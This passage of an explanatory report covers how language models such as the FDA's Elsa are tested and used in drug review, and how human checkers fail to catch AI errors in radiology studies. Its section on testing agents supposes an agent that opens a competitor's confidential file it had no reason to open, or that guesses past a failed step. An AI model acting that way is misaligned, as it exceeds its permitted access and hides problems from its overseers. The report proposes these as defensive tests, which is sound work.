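| Questions about FDA guidance | Proestel and colleagues | 112 questions | GPT-4 Turbo | 13% wrong or irrelevant, 17% incomplete |
| Questions about drug labels | Xiong and colleagues | 17,223 questions | Ten, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus | Best scores 56% (one section) and 47% (two sections) |
| Facts from FDA reviews | *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Performance in FDA Regulatory Science* | 324 responses | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 | 67%, 52% and 37% correct |
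| Basic facts from trial protocols | Shin and colleagues | 15 protocols | GPT-4o | 95% correct |
| Whether a drug caused an event | Ha and colleagues | 337 judgements | GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 | 58% to 80% matched experts |
| Likeliest cause of an event | Jung and colleagues | 45 reports | GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 | 87% to 92% matched experts |

Newer versions have superseded all of these models. The results for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are the most dated and are not a reliable guide to how a current system performs. The studies' lessons about testing remain useful for longer.

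The drug-label scores are probably too low, because Xiong and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers, and in a small check it accepted only two-thirds of the single-section answers that people considered correct. The drop in score from a single section to a whole label is more trustworthy than either score, because the same model graded both.

In Ha's study, experts judged the drug an "unlikely" cause in 61% of cases, so a program that always answered "unlikely" would have beaten the worst combination of model and prompt. The best combination did well on clear cases but poorly on those that experts rated "possible", the cases where a safety reviewer most needs help. Judging the quality of evidence is also difficult for language models. A model's ratings of bias in 29 trials matched those of experts 73% to 76% of the time, according to *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language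 Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*.

Jung's study is more encouraging, partly because it also tested people. Pharmacy students matched the experts 87% of the time, about the same as the models, while the suspect drug originally recorded in the database matched only 78% of the time. Matching the experts was made easier, though, because they accepted more than one drug in 28 of the 45 reports.

None of these studies was a trial of drug reviewers working on live applications with and without a model.

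### From a clean test to an error rate

Proestel's team first tried GPT-4 Turbo on ten questions and found no errors, but in the larger test it got 13% wrong. The two results are consistent, because with no errors in ten answers the true error rate could still be as high as 28%.

If each statement independently has the same chance *p* of being wrong, the probability of finding no errors in *n* statements is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%, which is roughly 3/*n*. A test that finds no errors in 300 statements therefore can't rule out an error rate of about 1%.

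At an error rate of 1%, a summary with 400 statements contains four errors on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. For a 95% chance that the summary has no errors, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 7,800. Showing that would take about 23,400 statements without an error, or 59 summaries.

#### When errors cluster

Errors in a summary often have a common cause. If the model reads the wrong column of a table, for example, it may get 40 numbers wrong at once. A test on a few long summaries is therefore much weaker than it looks. Suppose the 300 clean statements came from three summaries of 100 each, and errors within a summary had a correlation of only 0.05. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6, which leaves the equivalent of about 50 independent statements. The true error rate could then be as high as 6%.

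Clustering also changes how many summaries contain errors and how easily reviewers can find them. With an average error rate of 1%, nine summaries in ten might be perfect while the tenth has 40 errors. Only 10% of summaries would then contain an error, rather than the 98% expected if errors were independent. A reviewer who checked 20 random statements in the bad summary would find an error almost nine times in ten. If every summary had four scattered errors instead, the same check would find one less than a fifth of the time.

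Testers should therefore report how many summaries contain at least one error as well as how many statements are wrong. *CARE* (2026), a system that flags errors in medical summaries, counts fabrication by document. The result from 59 clean summaries holds even if errors cluster within summaries, as long as the summaries are independent of each other. Summaries of ten applications from one sponsor, for similar drugs and with the same table layout, may not be independent.

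#### Weighting errors by harm

A count treats a misspelled trial site and a missing death as equal. In this invented example, two models each summarise 20 applications, and the testers give a minor error 1 point, a serious one 10 and a critical one 100:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 30 | 8 |
| Serious errors | 2 | 3 |
| Critical errors | 0 | 1 |
| Total errors | 32 | 12 |
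| Weighted score | 50 | 138 |

Model B makes far fewer errors but is the worse choice for safety reviews. How much weight to give each type of error is a judgement, so the regulator should set the weights before the test. It should also set a separate limit on critical errors, because otherwise a model that omitted a death could still score well by getting many trivial details right.

Eser's study shows that a high average score can hide a serious omission. The AI drafts scored above 89% for correctness in every section, but every draft left out the required analysis of whether the mixtures given to animals contained the intended dose. The researchers had listed that omission in advance as an example of a critical error, yet they reported no critical errors. Weave, which makes the tool, ran the study with the drug company Takeda. A regulator should have someone outside the team that built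 its tool apply the definition of a critical error.

Severity also varies within one type of error. Williams cites a study of 12,999 sentences in clinical summaries. Fabrications appeared in 1.47% of the sentences, and 44% of those fabrications could have affected a patient's diagnosis or care. At those rates, a 400-sentence summary would contain about six fabrications, including two or three that could affect diagnosis or care.

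### Retesting after a change

Test results apply to one combination of model, prompt, search settings and document format. Athni (2026) reports in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* that the FDA has already switched Elsa's underlying model from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini. Reviewers would learn little about the Gemini version from tests of the Claude version.

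A new model may be better overall but make different kinds of errors. *Open-Weight LLMs Have Caught Up on Accuracy*, a newsletter article by Bansal, compared how newer models draft documents and found that some avoided inventing details but left out real content, while others filled gaps with invented values. A reviewer who has learned to watch for one fault may miss the other.

Changing only the prompt can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In the study of FDA antibiotic reviews, short prompts produced correct answers 59% of the time and detailed ones 44%. Rewording a question without changing its meaning can also change whether the answer is correct. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) put 1,664 questions to a model in two equivalent wordings, and in 38 cases one answer was right and the other wrong. A test should therefore include several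 wordings that reviewers would use, and run each one more than once.

After a small change, the regulator can rerun a fixed set of cases and look at every answer that differs from the previous version's. The total score can miss new errors. If the old version got 8 of 200 questions wrong and the new one gets a different 8 wrong, the score stays at 96%, but reviewers face eight new errors. If the underlying model changes, the regulator should run the full blind test on applications that nobody has used for tuning. It should keep some of these applications in reserve, because staff who see the same cases repeatedly will adjust the prompt to suit them.

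### Testing agents

According to the FDA, the May 2026 version of Elsa lets staff build custom agents and analyse data. An agent that works through 20 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, completes all of them correctly 82% of the time. Some agents notice and correct their own mistakes, so the real figure may be higher, but testers have to measure it.

Testers should score the agent's steps as well as its final answer. For a count of liver injuries, they would check whether the agent opened the right trial, chose the right group of patients, applied the right definition and ran correct code. An agent can reach the right total by making two mistakes that cancel out, and it will probably get the next count wrong.

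Planted errors make this kind of test easier to score. Lu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, generated ten sets of results from an artificial cancer trial and put 15 discrepancies into a copy of each. Any discrepancy reported in a clean original was a false alarm. Their system used GPT-5.2 to work out what each table label meant and ordinary code to do all the arithmetic. When the researchers reworded the labels, the system found 149 of the 150 discrepancies, while a version that needed exact wording found 53%. Seven biostatisticians who checked one set each did worse than the software, but they had an hour at most.

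This is good evidence for letting code do the arithmetic. It's weaker evidence that the system would catch errors in a real application, because the researchers planted only the kinds of error they had written the code to detect. A regulator could ask experienced reviewers to plant errors without telling the developers what they are.

Testers should also check how the agent handles a failed step. They can remove a table, supply two versions of the same file or make a search return nothing, then see whether the agent stops and reports the problem or carries on with a guess. They should run these tests on a copy of the agency's systems, and include a confidential file from a competing sponsor that the agent has no reason to open. If the agent opens that file, the regulator should fix the access controls before any reviewer uses the agent, even if its summary is accurate.

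## How the FDA and other drug regulators have put language models to use

The FDA gave all its staff a language model called Elsa in June 2025, and most of them now use it, according to the agency's figures. Most public information about Elsa comes from officials who promoted it and employees who spoke anonymously. The employees' best-known complaints concern the 2025 version, and the FDA has since changed the underlying model and the data it can access.

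### The launch in June 2025

Elsa grew out of CDER-GPT, an earlier tool at the FDA's drug centre, according to *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* (Chew and Yang, 2026). The consulting firm Deloitte developed it using Anthropic's model Claude, BioSpace reports. Reviewers first tried AI in a pilot. Makary, then commissioner, said on the agency's podcast that the scientist who did the FDA's first AI-assisted review "loved it", according to Law360's *FDA's AI Launch Raises Training and Accuracy Concerns*.

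The FDA launched Elsa on June 2, four weeks ahead of schedule, and announced that it could summarise adverse events, compare drug labels and write code for databases. The agency said staff were already using the tool to speed up reviews of trial protocols, shorten scientific evaluations and choose sites for inspection. Makary called the pilot "very successful", but the announcement doesn't give the number of reviewers, the tasks they tried or the errors they found.

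Some FDA employees told the news outlet STAT that the agency had rushed the launch, exaggerated what Elsa could do, and failed to set guardrails, as Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool ‘Elsa’ ahead of schedule*. Elsa's screen did display warnings that the tool could make mistakes, that users should verify its answers, and that human experts must make all regulatory decisions.

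*FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes early users' mixed results. One reviewer asked Elsa whether uploaded test reports departed from ISO technical standards, then checked its answers. The reviewer found two minor mistakes but didn't say how many answers there were, so the error rate is unknown. The task sounds more like device review than drug review.

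Two senior officials asked Elsa who the FDA's commissioner and chief counsel were. It named Robert Califf, who had left the agency, and Stacy Amin, who left in 2021. One of the officials pointed out that Elsa had no public data from after April 2024, which explains the error about Califf but not the one about Amin.

### Reports of invented studies

Later that month Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's AI chief, told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when staff work on documents, because the software forces it to cite them. He then clarified to RAPS (2025) that this applied only to searches of document libraries, and that Elsa could otherwise hallucinate like any other language model. Even the narrower claim was too strong, because a model can still misread the document it cites.

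On July 23, CNN published interviews with six current and former FDA employees. Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* reported that three had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, while three said it made up studies. Employees also said it misrepresented real research, and one said "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable". NBC Palm Springs' *Your Health Today* (2025), drawing on the same interviews, reported that Elsa also couldn't open many of the documents reviewers needed.

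Makary told CNN that he hadn't heard those specific concerns and that staff didn't have to use the tool. Walsh acknowledged that Elsa could hallucinate and said it was "no different" from many other models in this respect, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*. He suggested that more detailed questions would reduce the problem, Futurism reports. That isn't a dependable remedy, because detailed prompts produced fewer correct answers than short ones in the study of FDA antibiotic reviews covered in the previous section.

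The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent, was more combative, but it disputed CNN's sources more than the possibility that Elsa invents things. Its spokesperson said that CNN had taken information out of context and relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). A department spokesperson also told the news site NOTUS that language models "inherently hallucinate" and that the FDA had therefore added guardrails, disclaimers and training.

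NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* describes an FDA reviewer who stopped using Elsa to draft messages to drug companies when the messages cited FDA guidance, because it made up guidance documents. Colleagues told the reviewer that they had found one believable enough to search the agency's network for it. Another employee asked Elsa for a link to a passage of law that they knew existed, and got a broken link.

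Together with the officials' admissions, these accounts are good evidence that Elsa fabricated sources in 2025. They can't show how often, because nobody counted the correct answers and the accounts include only the fabrications that someone noticed. The department's objection about versions is stronger now than it was then, since the model and the search system have both changed. The FDA could settle the matter by publishing error rates for the old and new versions on the same tasks.

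### Agents and the move from Claude

On December 1, 2025, the FDA gave all employees access to AI agents for tasks with several steps, including reviewing products before approval, validating reviews, and monitoring safety after a product goes on sale. The FDA (2025) described their use as optional. It also gave staff two months to build their own agents for demonstration at an internal event in January.

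Validating a review may be one of the most useful of these tasks, because it adds a check without replacing an existing one. But if the agent uses the same model that wrote the draft, it may repeat the draft's mistakes. An agent that counts the deaths in the patient data again would be a better check than one that rereads the text and judges whether it sounds right.

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute between the company and the Pentagon. The health department cut off its employees' direct access to Claude the following Monday. Claude still worked inside Elsa at first, but the FDA notified staff on an internal website that Google's Gemini would become the main model, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*.

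An FDA employee told NOTUS that the change would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts", including a year spent training reviewers to write prompts. The employee considered Claude irreplaceable for study reviews, regulatory writing and statistical programming. This was one person's opinion of the two models, formed before the switch, but it is also evidence that some staff were using AI for the substance of reviews. In July 2025, Makary had told CNN that most staff used Elsa for its "organization abilities", such as finding studies and summarising meetings.

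Chew and Yang argued that the FDA couldn't just swap one model for the other, because it had tuned Elsa's prompts and document search to Claude. They wanted the agency to revalidate the whole system, and warned drug companies not to assume it had. They also pointed out that if reviewers used both versions on the same application, the official record could contain inconsistent AI analyses, which might help a company challenge the decision in court. Both work for firms that advise companies on such risks, but their technical point is sound.

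The agency also changed Elsa's host. In 2025 Elsa ran in Amazon's cloud for government data, according to Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025), and by May 2026 it ran in Google's. On March 26 a federal court paused the president's order, and the GSA (2026), which handles much federal purchasing, restored Anthropic's products to its own systems. It isn't clear whether Claude returned to Elsa.

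### Elsa 4.0 and the HALO data platform

Reviewers originally had to give Elsa documents themselves. In summer 2025 it had no access to the agency's files, partly because the FDA didn't want Anthropic's engineers to see them, a reviewer told NOTUS. On May 6, 2026, the FDA launched Elsa 4.0 together with its merged data platform, HALO. "Now, Elsa sits on top of our data," Walsh said in the announcement, although the FDA (2026) had only begun to connect Elsa to HALO.

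Elsa 4.0 can also generate documents, draw charts, convert scanned pages into searchable text and search a stored copy of web pages. The last two features should remove some causes of error in the first version, which couldn't look up anything recent, but they also give the model more material to misread, especially in old scans.

The fullest description of Elsa in use comes from Databricks, which sells the software HALO runs on and so has an interest in Elsa's success. *How the FDA Built an AI Platform*, by Databricks employee Just-Behr, describes how drug reviewers look up starting materials, the raw inputs for making a drug. This information is scattered across three to four million pages of applications. Reviewers used to open the documents one at a time and search for keywords, which took days. Software has now extracted the materials, suppliers and manufacturers from those pages in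 advance, so a reviewer can give Elsa an application number and get an answer in about three minutes.

This is a sensible use of AI, because the question is narrow and a reviewer can check each material against the application. But if the software missed a material during extraction, every reviewer who asks about that application will get the same incomplete answer. Athni warns that such errors can now spread through the review process, whereas a mistake in the earlier Elsa usually affected only one person's query.

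Staff also create hundreds of new agents a week, according to Just-Behr, by loading procedures and guidelines into Elsa. Many probably do simple jobs, such as answering questions about a centre's rules, but each combines a prompt and documents that nobody has tested together. If staff built 200 a week and each took two hours to test, the FDA would need ten full-time testers. It would be more realistic to let staff build agents freely for low-risk tasks and require a test before anyone uses one in a safety review.

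### Who uses Elsa, and for what

Officials and Databricks have published several figures for use, which measure different things:

| When | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 1% of staff | Regular use of generative AI | The Decoder |
| June 2025 | About 6,000 people | Average weekly users of Elsa | RAPS |
| December 2025 | More than 70% of staff | Voluntary use of Elsa | FDA |
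| April 2026 | More than 80% of staff | Use of generative AI | The Decoder |
| 2026 | 85% of staff | "Adoption" of Elsa | Just-Behr |

These figures all come from the FDA or its supplier, but it is believable that use rose. The FDA has about 16,000 employees, so 6,000 weekly users would be 38% of staff within weeks of the launch. The details are less reliable. According to Just-Behr's article, adoption had risen from under 1% to 85% roughly two months after launch, yet the FDA reported only "more than 70%" after six months. The article's title also refers to daily use, while its text refers to adoption, which could include someone who tried Elsa once.

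The figures don't separate drug reviewers from inspectors, lawyers and administrators, or summaries of deaths from summaries of meetings. To show how much its decisions rely on AI, a regulator would have to count the reviews in which staff used it and record which sections they used it for.

The FDA's list of AI uses grew by 148% between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank. Changes in what agencies have to report may explain part of the growth. A significant share of the systems at the main health agencies in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) were not yet in use, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS*.

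At the May 2026 conference that the law firm Skadden attended, officials described using AI for literature reviews, drafting and public-records requests, and to help judge how toxic substances are. They also acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters about drug advertising, according to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026), although officials had said publicly that the agency didn't use AI for enforcement or external communications. Staff might use AI only to search advertisements for suspicious claims, not to write the letters. But a company that receives such a letter has good reason to look up every source the letter cites.

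In 2025 the FDA repeatedly described Elsa as voluntary, so reviewers who distrusted it could easily decline to use it. But Walsh expected Elsa to become the main way to access the FDA's systems and data. If the agency retires its older search tools, reviewers who refuse to use Elsa would lose the quickest way to get the files.

### The promise that people verify everything

The FDA said of Elsa 4.0 that experts verify "all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". The agency hasn't explained how they do this, and each of these checks has become harder as Elsa has gained functions.

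When reviewers uploaded their own documents, they knew what the inputs were. Now that Elsa can search HALO, the software selects the passages, so verifying the inputs includes finding out what the search missed. Verifying the analysis was fairly simple when Elsa only summarised text, but if an agent writes a program to count abnormal liver tests, someone has to check the program, and a medical officer may not know how. "Output implementation" is the vaguest of the three. It could mean that staff check every statement against its source, or only that a person decides what to do with the answer.

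Walsh argued in 2025 that a mistake was unlikely to get out of the FDA because its work passes through several layers of people. Drug reviews do have such layers, including a team leader and a division director. One of them might well catch an invented study, but they could all miss an omission unless someone goes back to the data.

The FDA is also short of staff, and Athni warns that sudden cuts could leave too few people to check what Elsa produces. The audit trail that officials described in May might show whether staff check Elsa's output. If the trail records when a reviewer opens a source, the FDA could publish how often reviewers open sources before they sign.

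Even less evidence has been published on accuracy. No results from REN Bench are public, the tests FDA staff have published did not cover Elsa, and there appears to be no published trial comparing reviewers' work with and without it. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, asked in June 2025 for more information about how human oversight and validation would work, and the May 2026 statement doesn't include it.

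### How the health department classified the risk

The White House's testing and monitoring rules apply only to AI that an agency classifies as high-impact. The health department's published list of its AI systems for 2025 has nearly 450 entries, two of which it classified as high-impact. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*, one checks the identity of adults who offer to care for unaccompanied migrant children, and the other belongs to the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. The department therefore hadn't classified Elsa, or any other FDA system, as high-impact.

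Thirteen other systems fell into categories presumed high-impact under the rules, but the department decided that these systems weren't high-impact. It isn't clear whether Elsa was one of them. For at least two, the department's reason was that the output wasn't "a principal basis" for a decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, suspects that agencies are using this phrase to avoid the safeguards. The department didn't answer FedScoop's questions.

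The share of high-impact systems was 59% at the Department of Veterans Affairs and 36% at the Justice Department. These comparisons are suggestive but don't prove that the health department misclassified anything, because agencies do different work. NASA listed one high-impact system out of 425. The classification of Elsa may have been reasonable when staff used the tool mostly for meeting notes, but it deserves review now that Elsa can analyse data and write documents.

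A stricter label might not have produced much public evidence anyway. Agencies across the government listed 445 high-impact systems, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*. They reported that testing before use was in place for 45 and under way for 82. They left the question unanswered for the other 318, though they may have tested some of those systems.

Congress or an auditor could ask the FDA for Elsa's error rates. No published audit or congressional inquiry into the tool's accuracy is known.

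### Changes at the top

The officials who introduced Elsa have left. Makary resigned in May 2026, and by July Walsh and the acting chief information officer, Sridhar Mantha, had gone too. Kyle Diamantas, who became acting commissioner, said that AI was still a top priority. But Tala Fakhouri, an AI and regulatory strategy executive, said it was unclear who led and governed the agency-wide work, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

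In September the FDA created the post of deputy commissioner for technology and artificial intelligence and gave it to Jared Seehafer, a senior adviser in the commissioner's office. The health department linked the post to faster AI innovation, modern federal technology and an effective regulatory framework, BioSpace reports. Seehafer may therefore have to both promote and restrain AI, as the drug centre's AI Council does. It would help if someone outside his office could stop the use of a tool that fails its tests.

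The FDA has no permanent commissioner. The White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, in November. On November 30 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named Sara Brenner acting commissioner to replace Diamantas, who is leaving the agency. Brenner has been acting commissioner before and once worked in the FDA's device division. Some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). Whoever leads the agency inherits Makary's promise of human verification, but there is no public explanation of how staff keep it.

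### Europe and Britain

In September 2024 the EMA and the Heads of Medicines Agencies, a network of European national regulators, issued guiding principles for their staff on using language models in medicines regulation. Under the principles, staff should take care over what information they enter, check the output critically, keep learning how to use the models, and know whom to consult about problems. Agencies should define which uses they allow, train their staff and monitor the risks.

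The FDA gave its staff some of the same guidance through training and on-screen warnings. One advantage of the European principles is that outsiders can read them and ask whether an agency followed them. But they don't set a maximum error rate, so an agency could follow them closely and still not know how often its model leaves out a safety signal.

In 2025 the EMA introduced Scientific Explorer, an AI search tool that helps regulators find earlier scientific and regulatory information. Its task is more limited than Elsa's and easier to check, but a search that misses the most relevant decision could still lead to inconsistent advice.

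In an April 2024 plan, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency said it was exploring whether machine learning could make a first check of the documents in a medicines application for completeness and quality, before human assessors considered the evidence. Many mistakes in the completeness check would be noticed quickly, because a company would object if wrongly told that a document was missing, and an assessor would notice if the software had marked a missing document as present. Neither the British plan nor the European principles report how accurate any tool is, so they don't show whether these regulators' tools make fewer errors than Elsa.

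## Designing the human check so that it catches errors

The FDA relies on its staff to verify Elsa's output, and most hospitals rely on radiologists to catch an image model's mistakes. Experiments show that even experts with long experience often accept wrong output. How often they accept it seems to depend on when they see it and how easily they can check it, and whoever sets up the check can influence both.

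### How often experts follow wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

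| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI was simulated, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and no patient depended on the answers. Sánchez notes that this error rate is far higher than in systems in clinical use. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the study can't show how they would have done alone, and part of the gap reflects help from correct suggestions. The study is good evidence that experts can be misled, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a clinic.

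In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with real AI software. For the 14 cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% alone and 39% with AI. Eye-tracking showed that they fixed their gaze on these cases slightly less often with AI (0.44 times a second, down from 0.47). That change seems too small to explain the whole drop, so they may have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them.

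The same readers did better with AI on 14 healthy women whom the software had wrongly flagged, clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% when reading alone. They would have done worse if they had just followed its flags.

One possible explanation is that AI made the readers less willing to recall anyone. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found this shift when three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. With AI, their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. Reading so many mammograms with cancer had made them unusually suspicious, and the software, which the researchers had set for ordinary screening, made them less so. Two-thirds of the women in Taib's set had cancer, so some of the drop there may have the same cause.

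Taib's team suggests setting the software to miss as few cancers as possible, since readers can dismiss false flags. But AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks on the image to 34 seconds with four or more. A lower threshold for flagging could therefore use up some of the time AI was supposed to save.

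Another experiment found that training can protect people from wrong AI estimates, at least when the evidence is easy to check. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, junior trainees chose the right next step 45.3% of the time, down from 77.3%, while senior trainees slipped only from 90.7% to 89.3%. The senior trainees may have resisted because the text already described the findings and the false estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, whereas Dratsch's radiologists had to find and judge the abnormality themselves. This explanation fits research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which found that people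 defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

#### Advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3% for their reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points across all six cases. If it came entirely from the three altered cases, scores on those were about 28 points lower.

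The doctors chose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group to compare against, so the course may have helped somewhat. But it clearly didn't make the doctors immune to bad advice, which is a warning to anyone who hopes to meet the EU AI Act's human oversight duty mainly through training.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert. A second person who sees the first person's answer is therefore not a fully independent check.

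### Ignoring good advice

Experts can also give AI too little weight. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of about 55,000 women, AI read each mammogram separately from two radiologists. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer |
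|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% |

For every 1,000 mammograms that only the AI flagged, radiologists recalled 46 women and found about ten cancers. For every 1,000 that only one radiologist flagged, they recalled 142 women and found about five.

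This suggests that the radiologists undervalued the AI's flags, but doesn't prove it. They presumably recalled the women whose AI flags looked most convincing, so the 22% doesn't apply to the women they sent home. Most of those women were probably healthy. Counting interval cancers among them would show how many cancers the radiologists wrongly dismissed in their discussions, and the investigators planned to do this once enough time had passed.

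Al-Bazzaz's readers also used AI unevenly. After seeing its output, they withdrew 168 of their 572 flags but added a flag to only 6 of the 944 mammograms they had passed. Of the 168 women whose flags they withdrew, 57 had cancer.

### Whether a person improves on AI alone

Human checks have often failed to improve on a language model's own answers. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

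A later trial narrowed the gap by changing how the doctors and the model worked together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to list where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and to criticise each proposed diagnosis. The 70 doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before seeing its analysis and 85% when they saw the analysis first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which wasn't significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it.

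These trials used written cases, so the doctors had no information about the patient that the model lacked. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient, ask another question or order a test. The models in these trials are also old, and a newer one might make even fewer errors for the doctor to correct.

In imaging, the comparison between AI alone and radiologists using AI depends on how one weighs missed cancers against false alarms. In Al-Bazzaz's study, the AI alone flagged 261 of the 379 women with cancer and 15 of the 379 healthy women. The radiologists using AI flagged 295 women with cancer and 57 healthy women, so they found 34 more cancers but raised 42 more false alarms. That would be worthwhile in a group where half the women have cancer, but at 7 cancers per 1,000 women, the same rates would mean fewer than one extra cancer found and about 110 extra false alarms. Radiologists would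 probably recall fewer women in ordinary screening, so the study doesn't show which arrangement is better there.

AI can also make radiologists more accurate. RSNA (2025) announced an eye-tracking study in which radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI and gave more attention to suspicious areas. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, by the Milan radiologist Pesapane, describes a July 2026 study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. AI can therefore improve an expert's average accuracy and still lead them into errors they would have avoided alone.

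#### How much a checker can remove

Suppose an AI system gives the wrong answer in 5% of cases, or 500 of 10,000, and a person is responsible for checking its answers. If the checker catches 80% of the errors, 100 remain, so 1% of the final answers are wrong. If the checker catches only 30%, 350 remain, or 3.5%.

A checker can also change a right answer to a wrong one. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of errors the checker catches and *w* the share of right answers the checker spoils, the share of final answers that are wrong is:

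*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

| Errors caught | Right answers spoiled | AI errors left | New errors | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 0% | 3.5% | 0% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 2% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| 30% | 2% | 3.5% | 1.9% | 5.4% |

In the last row, the checker raises the error rate above the AI's own 5%. A checker who catches 30% of the errors does more harm than good if they also spoil more than about 1.6% of the right answers. This limit falls as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil.

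The example counts all errors equally. If a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm, a checker who adds some false alarms may still be worth having.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A more accurate system can make its checkers less careful. If its error rate fell from 5% to 2%, but the checker came to trust it and caught 30% of errors instead of 80%, the share of wrong final answers would rise from 1% to 1.4%.

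People miss a target more often when it is rare. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Harvard researcher Jeremy Wolfe as saying that missed cases rise as a disease becomes less common. Al-Bazzaz's study fits this. Half the women in it had cancer, and its radiologists found 81% of the cancers without AI. The radiologists who had read the same mammograms in ordinary screening recalled only 61%. The two groups were different people working in different conditions, so prevalence may not explain the whole gap.

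Wolfe was talking about disease, but an AI error is also a rare target. If one draft in 500 contains a serious error and a drug reviewer checks ten drafts a week, the reviewer will meet such an error about once a year. The rest of the time, a busy reviewer who checks carefully will find nothing serious and may reasonably conclude that the effort is wasted.

In several of the experiments, 30% to 50% of the advice was wrong, so they exaggerate the total number of mistakes that AI would cause in practice. But the frequent errors also gave participants many chances to notice a problem. When errors are rare, experts may accept a larger share of them.

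### When the expert should see the output

Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before opening the AI's. Older research on mammography software supports this. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which radiologists who saw the software's marks from the start read faster but found fewer cancers. Poor software was especially harmful when its marks were visible immediately. In MASAI, the large Swedish screening trial, readers looked at each mammogram before seeing the AI's marks, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026).

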